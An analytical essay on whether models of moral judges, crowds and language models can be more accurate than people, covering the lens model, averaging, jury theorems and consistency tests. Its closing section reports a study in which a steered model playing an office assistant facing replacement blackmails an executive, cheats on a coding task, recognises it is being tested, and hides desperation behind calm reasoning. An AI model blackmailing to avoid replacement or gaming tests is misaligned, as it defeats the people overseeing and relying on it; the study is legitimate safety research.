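Goldberg also used an equation that shows when a model will beat the judge it copies. It is called the lens model equation, and it splits the judge's accuracy into two parts:

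accuracy of judge = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

accuracy of model = G·Re

Accuracy here means the correlation with the correct answers. The other symbols are also correlations:

- Re measures how well the best possible linear formula, using the listed features, predicts the correct answers.
- Rs measures how well a linear formula predicts the judge's answers. Noise lowers it, and so does any use of the features that a linear formula can't copy.
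- G is the correlation between the outputs of those two formulas. It is high if the judge weighs the features roughly as she should.
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is high if the judge departs from her own formula in the cases where the correct answer departs from the best formula, and in the same direction.

Suppose G is 0.9, Re is 0.8 and Rs is 0.7. The model's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The first part of the judge's accuracy is 0.72 × 0.7, or about 0.50, and the second part is 0.43 × C. If C is zero, the judge's accuracy is 0.50, far below the model's. She matches the model only if C reaches about 0.50, which would mean that her departures from the formula contained a lot of valid insight.

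In Goldberg's study, G averaged 0.68, Re 0.46 and Rs 0.77. The 11 scores predicted the diagnoses rather poorly, so the psychologists needed much less extra insight to match their models. A C of about 0.13 would have been enough, but theirs averaged 0.08.

Emotional information that a model leaves out should show up in C. If a surgeon's bad feeling about a patient who looks fine on paper turns out to be right, it raises C. Goldberg's psychologists had only the questionnaire scores, so their low C is weak evidence about a surgeon who has met his patients. Feelings can also affect G. If Marta gives broken promises a lot of weight because she has spent years seeing people let down, a formula that copies her judgments will keep that weight.

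C also includes ways of combining features that a linear formula leaves out. A landslide may fully excuse a man for not reaching the lake, but it doesn't excuse a theft committed the same day. A formula that subtracts the same number of points for every landslide will get one of these cases wrong. Language models aren't limited to adding up weights, so they could learn from people's verdicts that the landslide excuses only one of these acts. They would still miss anything that wasn't in the written record.

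### What averaging removes

Averaging deals with noise more directly. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) describes the best-known example. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported that about 800 people at a country fair had guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses varied widely, but the median was 1,207 pounds, close to the ox's actual weight of 1,198 pounds.

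Suppose judges rate the wrongness of acts from 0 to 100, and their average error across all the cases and judges is the bias. Let σ be the standard deviation of the errors around that average, and let ρ be the correlation between two judges' errors across the cases. If all the judges are equally noisy and every pair has the same correlation, then for the average of n judges

mean squared error = bias² + σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

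Averaging n judges can't reduce the fraction ρ of the variance σ² that they share. It divides the rest, which is particular to each judge, by n.

With a bias of 10, a σ of 20 and a ρ of 0.2, the mean squared error for one judge is 100 + 400 = 500. Averaging 25 judges reduces it to about 193, but adding more judges can't bring it below 180, of which 100 comes from the bias and 80 from the errors the judges share.

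Averaging therefore doesn't remove a prejudice that every judge holds, but the prejudice won't always appear as bias in this formula. Suppose half the cases involve immigrants, and every judge is 10 points too harsh on them and 10 points too lenient on everyone else. The errors average to zero, so the formula gives no bias. The prejudice raises ρ instead, because the judges all make the same errors on the same cases. An organisation that checked only whether its panel was too harsh overall would miss it.

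Copying a judge has the same limit. Goldberg quotes a 1965 book in which Cronbach and Gleser warn that if judges share misconceptions about some piece of information, a simulation of them will weigh it wrongly too. They made the inheritance objection about half a century before language models.

A single person can also be more accurate than the crowd. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) points out that earlier work had mostly compared crowds with their average member, and asks when relying on one skilled judge would be better. In the example above, someone with no bias and a σ of 13 would have an error of 169, lower than any panel could reach. The average of the ratings from Goldberg's 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses, while the best psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.39.

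It is hard to identify that person without the correct answers. Goldberg found that models of psychologists who agreed closely with the group did about as well as the group itself, but models of those who agreed less did either much better or much worse. Someone who rejects nearly everyone's moral views may likewise be a reformer or a crank, and we can't tell which just by measuring how far her views are from the average.

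If the group's average response is itself the standard, however, the group has no bias by definition, and its shared errors disappear because they are part of the average. Only the variance particular to each judge remains, which is 320 in the example. The error is therefore 320 for one randomly chosen judge and about 13 for the average of 25, and it approaches zero as the sample grows. Averaging is then a reliable way to find the right answer but, as in the ceiling argument, no tracker can improve on the average of the whole group.

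If the standard is how the group would respond when calm and well informed, the bias and the shared errors return. They are now the amount by which people's actual responses systematically differ from the ones they would give in those conditions, and asking more people won't reduce them.

### Scales and connected questions

Dietrich and List point out that an average makes sense only if the scale isn't arbitrary. Suppose three people judge two acts. They call the first "all right", "all right" and "very wrong", and they all call the second "a little wrong". If we score the labels 0, 1 and 2, the second act has the higher average. If we score "very wrong" as 10 instead, the first act has the higher average. We can't determine from the acts which scoring is correct. The median avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the labels. It is "all right" for the first act and "a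 little wrong" for the second under either scoring.

Panels can also contradict themselves when they answer connected questions. Dietrich and List use climate experts to illustrate this, but the story of the ashes works just as well:

| | Could he have gone to the lake? | If he could have gone, did he do wrong? | Did he do wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her neighbour | Yes | No | No |
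| Her sister | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each person's answers are consistent, a tracker that learned the majority answer to each question separately would output three verdicts that no consistent person could accept together. Averaging can also make answers look more orderly than they are. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) found a stable ranking of moral principles that was only an artifact of averaging.

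### Majorities and independence

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published his jury theorem, the classic result for questions with two possible answers. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they vote independently, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows. If each voter has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

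The theorem also works in reverse. If each voter has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. On a realist view of the slave society, each free adult is more likely to be wrong than right about slavery, so polling more of them would make the majority more likely to be wrong.

Votes are independent, in the sense that matters here, if once we know the correct answer to a case, knowing how one person voted doesn't help us predict how another will vote. The votes of jurors who have all heard the same manipulative prosecutor are not independent, even if the jurors never speak to one another.

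Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how badly language models fail it. Nine models from seven developers answered questions about text, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct and calculated how many independent voters the nine models were worth:

effective number of voters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This is the averaging formula in another form, since dividing σ² by the effective number gives the variance of the average. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters, and adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6.

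The models' majority answer was right 72% of the time, whereas a majority of independent voters with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best single model did better than the majority. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about one question in eleven.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions with an answer key. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. Models share much of their training data and methods, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns that standard ways of combining votes may not suit judges that are not independent of one another.

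### Pooling the moral verdicts of language models

None of those questions was moral, but moral verdicts from different models may be at least as closely related. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), human annotators agreed with one another on moral labels 88% of the time, and the leading models agreed with one another more often than that. Adding a second or third model to a panel will therefore rarely change the verdict. This doesn't show that the models share errors, because they would also agree if they were all correct.

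In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to combine the judgments of models that disagree. They used 42,501 dilemmas that people had posted on Reddit, mostly about conflicts in their own lives. Four or five models scored the conduct in each dilemma from 0 to 1 on how acceptable it was under each of five approaches to ethics, such as utilitarianism and deontology.

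The method starts with a guess about how each model scores acceptable and unacceptable conduct. It uses these guesses and the models' actual scores to calculate the probability that each act is acceptable, then uses those probabilities to improve its estimates of how each model scores. It repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change. Models whose scores clearly and consistently separate acceptable from unacceptable conduct get more influence.

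To test their method, Yuan and colleagues added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. In a plain average, its extreme answers had so much influence that the result matched the fake model more closely than it matched any real one. Their own method gave the fake model little weight. This is an improvement, and it requires no moral standard, because random answers can be identified by their lack of relation to the other models' answers.

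If one model condemned slavery and the others approved of it, the method would count the disagreement against the model that condemned it. Yuan and colleagues also adjusted the model that agreed least with the consensus, by changing how it represented the names of the two theories on which it differed most. Its agreement with the consensus on deontology rose from 38 to 59 out of 100. This made it more like the other models, but not necessarily more accurate. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they aim for coherence rather than correctness, and say that what makes one moral consensus better than another remains an open question.

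*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) measured how closely models matched the proportions of people who gave each verdict on a dilemma. A council of several models came closer than any single model, perhaps because pooling removed some of their individual quirks, but it was still off by 0.22 on average. If 60% of people called an act acceptable, an error of that size would put the council's figure at 38% or 82%. On the most contested dilemmas, the average error was about 0.3.

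Models can also pool their views by discussing a case. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) found that models gave more utilitarian verdicts on dilemmas when they tried to reach a consensus than when they judged alone. If discussion only removed noise, the verdicts would vary less but their average would stay the same. Discussion instead shifted the average towards utilitarianism, which is an improvement only if the utilitarian verdicts were right.

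### A person's settled view

Averaging also works on one person's verdicts. If people's answers in the retest study combined settled views with unrelated momentary errors, the study's reliability of 0.66 implies that

correlation between one answer and the settled view = √0.66 ≈ 0.81

Someone's answer on a particular day therefore reflects her settled view imperfectly. The average of her answers on three days would have a correlation of about 0.92 with that view. A tracker that had learned her settled view from many of her past answers could match it more closely than her own answer on a bad day would.

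Researchers can't observe a settled view directly, but they could test whether a tracker had learned it by checking whether it predicted people's answers on a new day better than their own answers from the week before did. Under the same assumptions, any tracker that correlated above 0.66 with the new answers would be closer to people's settled views than their own answers on a single day.

To do this, the tracker would need information about each person. The 0.66 describes how people differ on the same dilemma, so a language model that gave everyone the same verdict would predict none of those differences. Software trained on each person's choices, like the kidney models, would be more likely to predict them.

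The calculation also assumes that all week-to-week variation is error. If some of the changes were reasoned, a tracker that averaged them away would report a view the person no longer held. People might also have repeated first answers they remembered, which would make their judgments look more reliable than they are.

Capturing Marta's settled view would be progress on a moral question according to Prinz's theory, but to a realist it would only make the tracker more accurate about what Marta thinks.

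### Whether these gains carry over to morality

Goldberg could check his models because hospitals had diagnosed the patients, and Galton's ox had a weight. There is a good argument that denoising should help even where nobody can check the answers. Random errors have no connection with the correct answer, whatever makes it correct. If C is zero, the lens model equation implies that

accuracy of model = accuracy of judge / Rs

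Since Rs is less than 1 for any real judge, the model correlates more strongly with the standard than the judge does, even if we don't know what the standard is. *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) similarly finds that modelling judges improves their judgments slightly under almost any realistic conditions, and recommends the method for cases where the standard is missing or vague.

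However, the argument works only if the judge is more right than wrong. Suppose a slaveholder's verdicts about how to treat slaves have a correlation of −0.30 with the correct ones, and Rs is 0.7. The verdicts of a model of him would have a correlation of −0.43. He may sometimes have spared a slave a punishment because of a passing mood, and the model would remove those exceptions along with the rest of his noise.

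The argument also assumes that C is small, and nobody can measure C without knowing the correct answers. The low value in Goldberg's study comes from psychiatric diagnosis, and moral judgment may be different. If Marta's pang sometimes leads her to make a justified exception, a simple model of her would treat the exception as noise.

The existing studies offer little direct evidence. In most of the tasks that Kaufmann and Wittmann reviewed, researchers could check the answers against an event or a test score. Only four tasks used somebody's judgment as the standard, such as one doctor's opinion of the severity of a patient's heart failure. These four are the most similar to moral judgment, and their average gain was only 0.03, with a margin of error wide enough to include a substantial loss.

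Evidence about crowds has the same limitation. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) notes that combining independent and diverse views can improve accuracy, but says this isn't enough to show that an aggregate moral judgment is correct or better justified.

A formula can sometimes improve a decision with a moral side even when people disagree about the standard. Dawes describes a 1974 dispute in Denver, where the police wanted a bullet that was better at stopping attackers and their critics feared it would cause worse injuries. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked policymakers what mattered in a bullet and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on those points. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each point should count, so the researchers weighted the points equally. Their formula picked a bullet that was more likely than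 the one in use to stop an attacker and less likely to cause serious injury or harm bystanders. The city council accepted it.

The new bullet was better in every respect that the policymakers cared about, so people could see that it was an improvement without knowing the correct weights. One kidney patient rarely has a stronger claim than another in every respect. If one patient would gain more years of life and the other has waited longer, a formula can make people's choices between them more consistent, but someone still has to decide how many years of life a year of waiting is worth.

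## Whether a more consistent judge is a more accurate one

A formula for choosing between kidney patients could count a year on the waiting list as worth one year of life, or as worth ten. Either formula would be consistent, but the two would sometimes select different patients, so consistency isn't enough to make a judge accurate. But if two of a judge's decisions contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong.

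### Four kinds of consistency

Researchers who test whether a judge is consistent may be looking for any of these:

- **Repetition:** the judge gives the same answer when someone asks the same question again in the same words.
- **Rewording:** the judge gives the same answer to two descriptions of one case. If Marta condemns the man for "breaking his promise", she should also condemn him for "not keeping his word".
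- **Like cases:** the judge gives the same answer to two cases that don't differ in any way that matters morally, such as the story of the ashes with a man and with a woman.
- **Ranking:** the judge's comparisons don't go round in a circle. If Marta thinks that theft is worse than lying and lying is worse than rudeness, she should think that theft is worse than rudeness.

A judge can pass some of these tests and fail others. A program that condemned an act whenever the story describing it had an odd number of typed characters would always repeat its answer, but adding one comma would reverse the verdict. A program that condemned every act would pass the tests of repetition, rewording and like cases, but it would be useless as a judge.

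The tests also rest on different assumptions. Rewording a case is a fair test only if the new description keeps everything that matters morally. Testing whether a judge treats like cases alike requires a view about what matters, and a deontologist and a consequentialist may disagree about whether two trolley cases are alike. A test of ranking assumes that if act A is morally worse than B, and B is worse than C, then C can't be worse than A, which a few philosophers deny.

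### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a judge reads two descriptions of each of N cases and answers "wrong" or "not wrong" each time. In F of the cases, the two answers are opposite. One answer in each of these cases must be mistaken. In the other cases the two answers agree, so they are both right or both mistaken. If both are mistaken in W cases, then

error rate = (F + 2W) / 2N = f/2 + w

where f is the flip rate, F/N, and w is the share of cases that the judge steadily gets wrong, W/N. Since w can't be less than zero, the error rate is at least half the flip rate. If a judge flips on 140 of 1,000 cases, at least 140 of its 2,000 verdicts are wrong, which is 7%. (People reversed 14% of their verdicts on the average dilemma in the retest study, so the same minimum applies to them, unless some had good reasons to change their minds.)

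We can tell that at least 140 verdicts are wrong without knowing which ones. The bound also holds when there are more than two possible verdicts, because two different verdicts on one case can't both be correct. Similarly, if Marta rates the wrongness of the same act at 8 and then at 5, her two errors add up to at least 3 points, whatever the correct rating is. And if someone judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, at least one of those comparisons is mistaken.

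A response-dependence theorist might object that the standard itself could change with the description, because calm and informed people might condemn an act under one description and excuse it under another. She can avoid this problem by requiring that the people who set the standard have read both descriptions, since someone who knows that they describe the same act has a reason to respond to both in the same way.

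### Removing contradictions without removing mistakes

A developer could eliminate the flips by training the model to give one verdict per case. If the model made no other mistakes, its error rate before this training was 7%. If the training always keeps the correct verdict, the error rate falls to zero. If it always keeps the mistaken one, 280 of the 2,000 verdicts are now wrong, and the error rate doubles to 14%. More generally, if the training keeps the correct verdict with probability q,

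error rate = f(1 − q) + w

When q is one half, this equals f/2 + w, the model's original error rate. So a developer who settled every flip by tossing a coin would make the model perfectly consistent but, on average, no more accurate. As with Condorcet's voters, the majority verdict over many rewordings beats a coin toss only if the model is right on most wordings of the case.

A judge can also be perfectly consistent from the start and still do badly. A program that condemns an act only if it was illegal in a particular country in 1850 might never change its verdict on a case, yet get the same 40% of cases wrong every time. A judge that changes its verdict on 14% of cases and makes no other mistakes is far more accurate.

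Flip rates are more useful for comparing two versions of the same model, which may have nearly the same w. If w is equal, a version that flips 14 points less often is only 7 points more accurate. It loses that advantage if the share of cases on which it is steadily wrong is more than 7 points higher.

### Contradictions as clues

Contradictions do show where to look for mistakes. Suppose the judge with 140 flips is also consistently wrong on 30 of the other 860 cases. Every flipped case contains a mistake, but only about one in 29 of the others does. If a reviewer settles 80% of the flipped cases correctly, the number of wrong verdicts in them drops from 140 to 56.

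The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar think people already use contradictions in roughly this way, and call the process *moral consistency reasoning*. A person notices that she judges two similar cases differently and looks for a morally relevant difference between them. If she can't find one, she has a reason to revise one of her judgments.

Singer's best-known argument about charity can persuade people through consistency reasoning. Most people think it would be wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but not wrong to buy the shoes when the money could save a child in another country. Singer argues that distance makes no moral difference, and some people who can't find another relevant difference decide to give more. In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May say that consistency reasoning, along with two other kinds of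 reasoning, can lead to progressive change on charitable giving, gay rights and eating meat. Critics doubt that the available evidence shows reasoning caused such changes in the past.

Greene advises people to rely more on slow reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar. Consistency reasoning needn't favour either the fast or the slow system in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, Campbell and Kumar consider it well suited to handling conflicting input from the two.

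However, a person who finds a contradiction in her judgments still has to decide which one to give up. Someone convinced by Singer's comparison could conclude that she may let the child in the pond drown. Hardly anyone does, presumably because people are much surer about the pond, and their horror at the thought of a drowning child may be partly why they are so sure. In *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, Paulo (2019) complains that most philosophers who reason from cases aren't very explicit about how they resolve inconsistencies. In his own method, which builds on Campbell and Kumar's, an intuition about a case is a reason that other reasons can defeat.

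If an affect-free tracker attached a probability to each verdict, it could use a similar method, keeping the more probable verdict whenever two conflicted. This would be more accurate than choosing at random only if the verdicts it rated more probable were more often correct. To check that, researchers would need a standard of correctness, or at least some cases where everyone accepts the answer.

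### When agreement is evidence of truth

A judge's verdicts can support one another, as the parts of a good explanation do, rather than merely avoid contradiction. Philosophers call this *coherence*, and it often seems to be a sign of truth. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson 2002) gives an example with three witnesses. One says that John was at the scene of a robbery, another that he has a gun, and a third that he put a large sum in the bank soon afterwards. None of them is very credible alone, but together they are convincing. Olsson also points out that a well-written novel is usually false, though it may be more coherent than reality.

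The difference is where the statements come from. Olsson defends two conditions that he finds in the work of the American philosopher C. I. Lewis. The witnesses must be at least partly independent of one another, and each must be at least slightly reliable, so that hearing a witness report something raises the probability that it is true.

To see how much these conditions matter, suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. A witness names the culprit 40% of the time and otherwise picks an innocent suspect at random. If the witness names Steve, the probability that Steve is guilty rises from 10% to 40%. If a second, independent witness also names him, it rises to 80%. But if the second witness copied the first, it stays at 40%. And if both witnesses picked names at random, it stays at 10%, even though they agree.

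The philosopher Laurence BonJour thought that enough agreement between independent witnesses could create credibility even if none of them had any alone. Olsson argues that it can't, because coherence can only amplify existing credibility. If he is right, and a debunker shows that a whole class of intuitions is insensitive to moral truth, the coherence of those intuitions can't make them credible.

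A single judge's opinions also aren't independent of one another. A person's moral opinions can fit together partly because the same upbringing shaped them all. A language model's answers to ten rewordings of a question all come from the same trained system, so ten matching answers are not much better evidence than one.

Even independent and fairly reliable sources don't make coherence a simple guide to truth. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, consider pairs of statements from two independent sources that are equally reliable. Let a₀ be the probability, before anyone reports anything, that both statements are true, a₁ the probability that exactly one is false, and a₂ the probability that both are. Reliability, r, runs from 0 for a worthless source to 1 for one that never reports a falsehood. Once both sources have reported,

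probability that both statements are true = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁(1 − r) + a₂(1 − r)²)

They compare two pairs:

| | Both true (a₀) | One false (a₁) | Both false (a₂) | Probability that both are true if r = 0.9 | Probability that both are true if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Pair B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.29 |

The statements in pair B are nearly always both true or both false, so pair B seems more coherent than pair A. Pair B is also more probable if the sources are very reliable, but pair A is more probable if they are less reliable. So whichever pair we call more coherent, it is less likely to be true than the other at one of these levels of reliability. With three or more statements, the problem remains even when both sets were equally probable beforehand. Bovens and Hartmann think the best solution is to give up the assumption that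 we can always say which of two sets is more coherent.

Someone comparing two moral outlooks therefore can't tell which is truer from their coherence alone. She also has to know how reliable the judgments in each outlook are, which is usually what people are arguing about.

Coherence matters more directly on Street's constructivism, where Marta's own outlook sets the standard. But she could still resolve a contradiction badly by giving up a judgment that most of her outlook supports and keeping one that it doesn't.

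### Conflicts between values

Some contradictions may come from a real conflict between values. Suppose a nurse discovers that a close friend on the ward has been stealing painkillers. When the question mentions patients' safety, Marta might say that the nurse should report her friend, but when it mentions their friendship, Marta might say that she shouldn't. Both considerations matter, so a judge that gave the same answer each time might seem to have missed one.

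Brand Ballard (2003), in *Consistency, common morality, and reflective equilibrium*, goes further and considers whether common morality is itself inconsistent. If it is, a tracker that copied it faithfully would also contradict itself, and correcting the tracker would mean departing from what ordinary people think. Brand Ballard suggests that medical ethicists who try to bring principles and judgments into agreement may have to revise ordinary morality more than they admit.

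But a conflict between values can make a question hard without making two opposite answers correct. Marta could say every time that the nurse has strong reasons on both sides and that the patients' safety matters slightly more. If the reasons are exactly balanced, she could say every time that the nurse may do either. Either way, she would be consistent without ignoring friendship or safety.

The objection is stronger against tests that don't allow such answers. If a judge has to say which of two equally bad acts is worse, neither choice is a mistake, so changing its answer the second time doesn't prove an error. A judge's error rate must be at least half the rate at which it changes its answers only if one answer is better than the other.

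One version of the objection is also testable. Perhaps a judge has several complete rankings of moral wrongs, with loyalty high in one and fairness high in another, and uses a different ranking each time. Her answers would vary, but only within limits. Suppose she calls cruelty worse than cheating 90% of the time, and cheating worse than rudeness 90% of the time. Any ranking that treats rudeness as worse than cruelty must also treat cheating as worse than cruelty or rudeness as worse than cheating, and each of these happens only 10% of the time. So she must call cruelty worse than rudeness at least 80% of the time. If she does so less often, no mixture of rankings can explain her answers.

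### Five models rank moral wrongs

The study *Do large language models rank moral values?* applied this test and two others to five language models. The researchers used six groups of seven one-sentence stories, ranging from the most severe wrongs to the least. Each story in a group was about a different kind of wrong: physical harm, emotional harm, unfairness, restricting someone's freedom, disrespect for authority, disloyalty or degradation. For each of the 21 possible pairs in a group, the model had to answer "1" or "2" to say which act was morally worse. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of answers for each model.

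The researchers used the model's probabilities for "1" and "2" as its next word, so they didn't have to ask each question many times. A set fitted a single ranking if the more probable answers contained no circles. It fitted decisively if each of those answers also had a probability of at least 90%.

| Model | Sets that fit one ranking | Sets that fit one decisively | Sets that fit a mixture of rankings | Groups with the same result in both orders |
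|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| All models | 36 of 60 (60%) | 8 of 60 (13%) | 13 of 60 (22%) | 4 of 30 (13%) |

The models' answers fit a ranking in 60% of sets, far more often than random answers would. Of the roughly 2.1 million ways to answer 21 such questions, only 5,040, or 0.24%, contain no circles, so coin tosses would fit a ranking in about one set in 400.

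A ranking can come from something other than moral considerations, though. Suppose the stories are on a fixed list and the earlier one in each pair always appears as option 1. A program that always answered "1" would produce a perfectly consistent and decisive ranking, but it would just be the order of the list. Swapping the options in each pair would reverse the ranking.

Some of the results closely resemble this. In Gemini's fifth group, with the options in one order, the worst act was a man whipping his pony and the least bad was a coach celebrating with the team that had just beaten his own. When the options were reversed, these two acts swapped places. Each set of answers fitted a single ranking, but the verdict flipped between the two sets on 20 of the 21 pairs. At least 20 of the 42 answers were therefore wrong, unless some of the acts were equally bad.

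Reversing the options changed the result in 26 of the 30 groups, or 87%. In two of the other four, the answers formed the same cycle in both orders. Only two groups, both from GPT-5.2, produced the same complete ranking in both orders.

These results also count against the idea that the models were switching between several rankings, since only 22% of sets fitted any mixture of rankings. Value conflict could still explain some of the failures if different pairs of stories make different values prominent, because the mixture would then change from pair to pair. But it is much harder to see why a conflict between values would make the order of the options matter.

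The researchers then averaged each model's probabilities over its 12 sets. Four of the five models now fitted a single ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Gemini's averages also fitted a mixture of rankings, although none of its 12 sets had. For Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking was one that the model hadn't produced in any set. (The paper says the same of GPT-5.2, but its detailed results list GPT-5.2's averaged ranking for the fourth group.)

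Averaging over the two orders is a sensible way to cancel a preference for the first or second option, so the averaged ranking might reveal a real tendency. But the ranking might reflect how bad the particular stories were rather than which principles they broke, since in every group human raters had scored the story about physical harm as more severe than the one about disloyalty. The average also doesn't describe the answer a user gets, because a user normally asks a question in only one order.

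The researchers ran all the models without extended reasoning because they couldn't extract the probabilities after a model had deliberated. They leave open whether deliberation would make the rankings more orderly. They say that a consistent ranking is necessary for weighing moral considerations but isn't enough to show that a model does so. For example, other scientists have found that female cichlid fish choose mates without circular preferences, but people don't take this as a sign of moral insight.

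### Rewording nearly 3,000 everyday dilemmas

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested rewording on a larger scale. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then judged whether the poster, the other person, everyone or nobody was to blame, or said they needed more information.

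Some rewrites changed only trivial details, such as the weather. Others changed the point of view, for instance by calling the poster "the main person". A third type added a sentence meant to sway the verdict, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted". In a separate test on a smaller sample, van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the instructions instead of the posts.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
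|---|---|
| Trivial details | 7.5% |
| An added sentence meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Posting the dilemma with no instructions | 55.0% |

When the models judged each unchanged post three times, their verdicts differed on 8.3% of posts, so trivial details seem to have made little difference. Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. If those rewrites kept everything that mattered, at least 12% of the verdicts in the comparison were wrong.

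Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new point of view can subtly alter things that matter, such as how clear someone's intentions are. The instructions for these versions also worded the possible verdicts differently, which may have caused some of the flips. The 55% figure is less certain still, because another model sorted the free-form replies into verdicts and often disagreed with human reviewers.

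The bound doesn't apply to the sentences meant to sway the verdict, because they may contain evidence. If most of the poster's friends think he overreacted, perhaps he did. Some of the changes in verdict are harder to defend. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her anxious. When his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him, although what he had done was the same.

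How consistent a model was when a question was repeated was a poor guide to how consistent it was when the instructions changed. GPT-4.1 was the steadiest model under repetition, giving three identical verdicts on 96% of posts. But it changed 39% of its verdicts when the instructions moved to the system message, compared with 19% for DeepSeek, which had been the least steady under repetition. This comparison used only 100 posts, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be chance.

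Four models designed to reason at length, including DeepSeek R1 and a version of Claude, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the instructions changed. The three that displayed their reasoning rechecked their conclusions most often on the posts where their verdicts were least stable. They may have rechecked more because those cases were hard, so this doesn't show that rechecking made the verdicts worse. All the models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent.

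Verdicts that nobody was to blame flipped after 54% of the rewrites, compared with 9% for verdicts that the other person was to blame. A developer could therefore lower a model's flip rate by training it to blame the other person more often. A model that always blamed the other person would never flip, but it would be wrong about every poster who was solely at fault.

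## Whether trained language models are free of affect and its biases

Many of the models in these tests contradicted themselves, but a language model can do that without feeling anything. Someone who distrusts human emotion could still hope that language models avoid the mistakes emotion causes.

That hope could rest on the weaker claim that models feel no emotion, or on the stronger claim that they also have no *functional* emotion, meaning no internal state that works as an emotion does. Whether a machine could feel anything is an open question, but researchers can look for functional emotions, and these matter more for accuracy. If such a state makes a model harsher towards promise-breakers, its verdict on the ashes will be harsher whether or not the model feels anything.

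### Emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for functional emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "brooding" and "vindictive". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word itself. The researchers then recorded the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers at each step of the text, as it processed the stories. For each emotion they calculated

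emotion vector = average activity on stories about that emotion − average activity across all the emotions

and removed patterns that were also common in emotionally neutral text. The vector is a direction in the model's internal activity, and it counts as more active the further the activity at some point in a text extends in that direction.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, the researchers wrote a message in which a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol. The "afraid" vector became more active as they raised the dose to a dangerous level, though they changed only the number in the message.

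To test whether the vectors affect what the model does, the team *steered* it by adding some of a vector to its internal activity, or subtracting some, while it worked. In one experiment the model chose one activity from each of a series of pairs, and the team gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players have. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that gains 212 points will be chosen 77% of the time over one that previously had the same score.

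Steering also affected misconduct. In one test, the model plays an office assistant that is about to be replaced and discovers that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, it has to write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than is possible without cheating.

| | No steering | More "desperate" | Less "desperate" | More "calm" | Less "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmails the executive | 22% | 72% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
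| Cheats on the programming task | 30% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The blackmail figures come from an early version of the model because the released version too often recognised that it was being tested. When the team made the model more "desperate" on the programming task, it cheated, but its written reasoning showed no sign of desperation. A calm tone is therefore poor evidence that a functional emotion did not influence a model's verdict.

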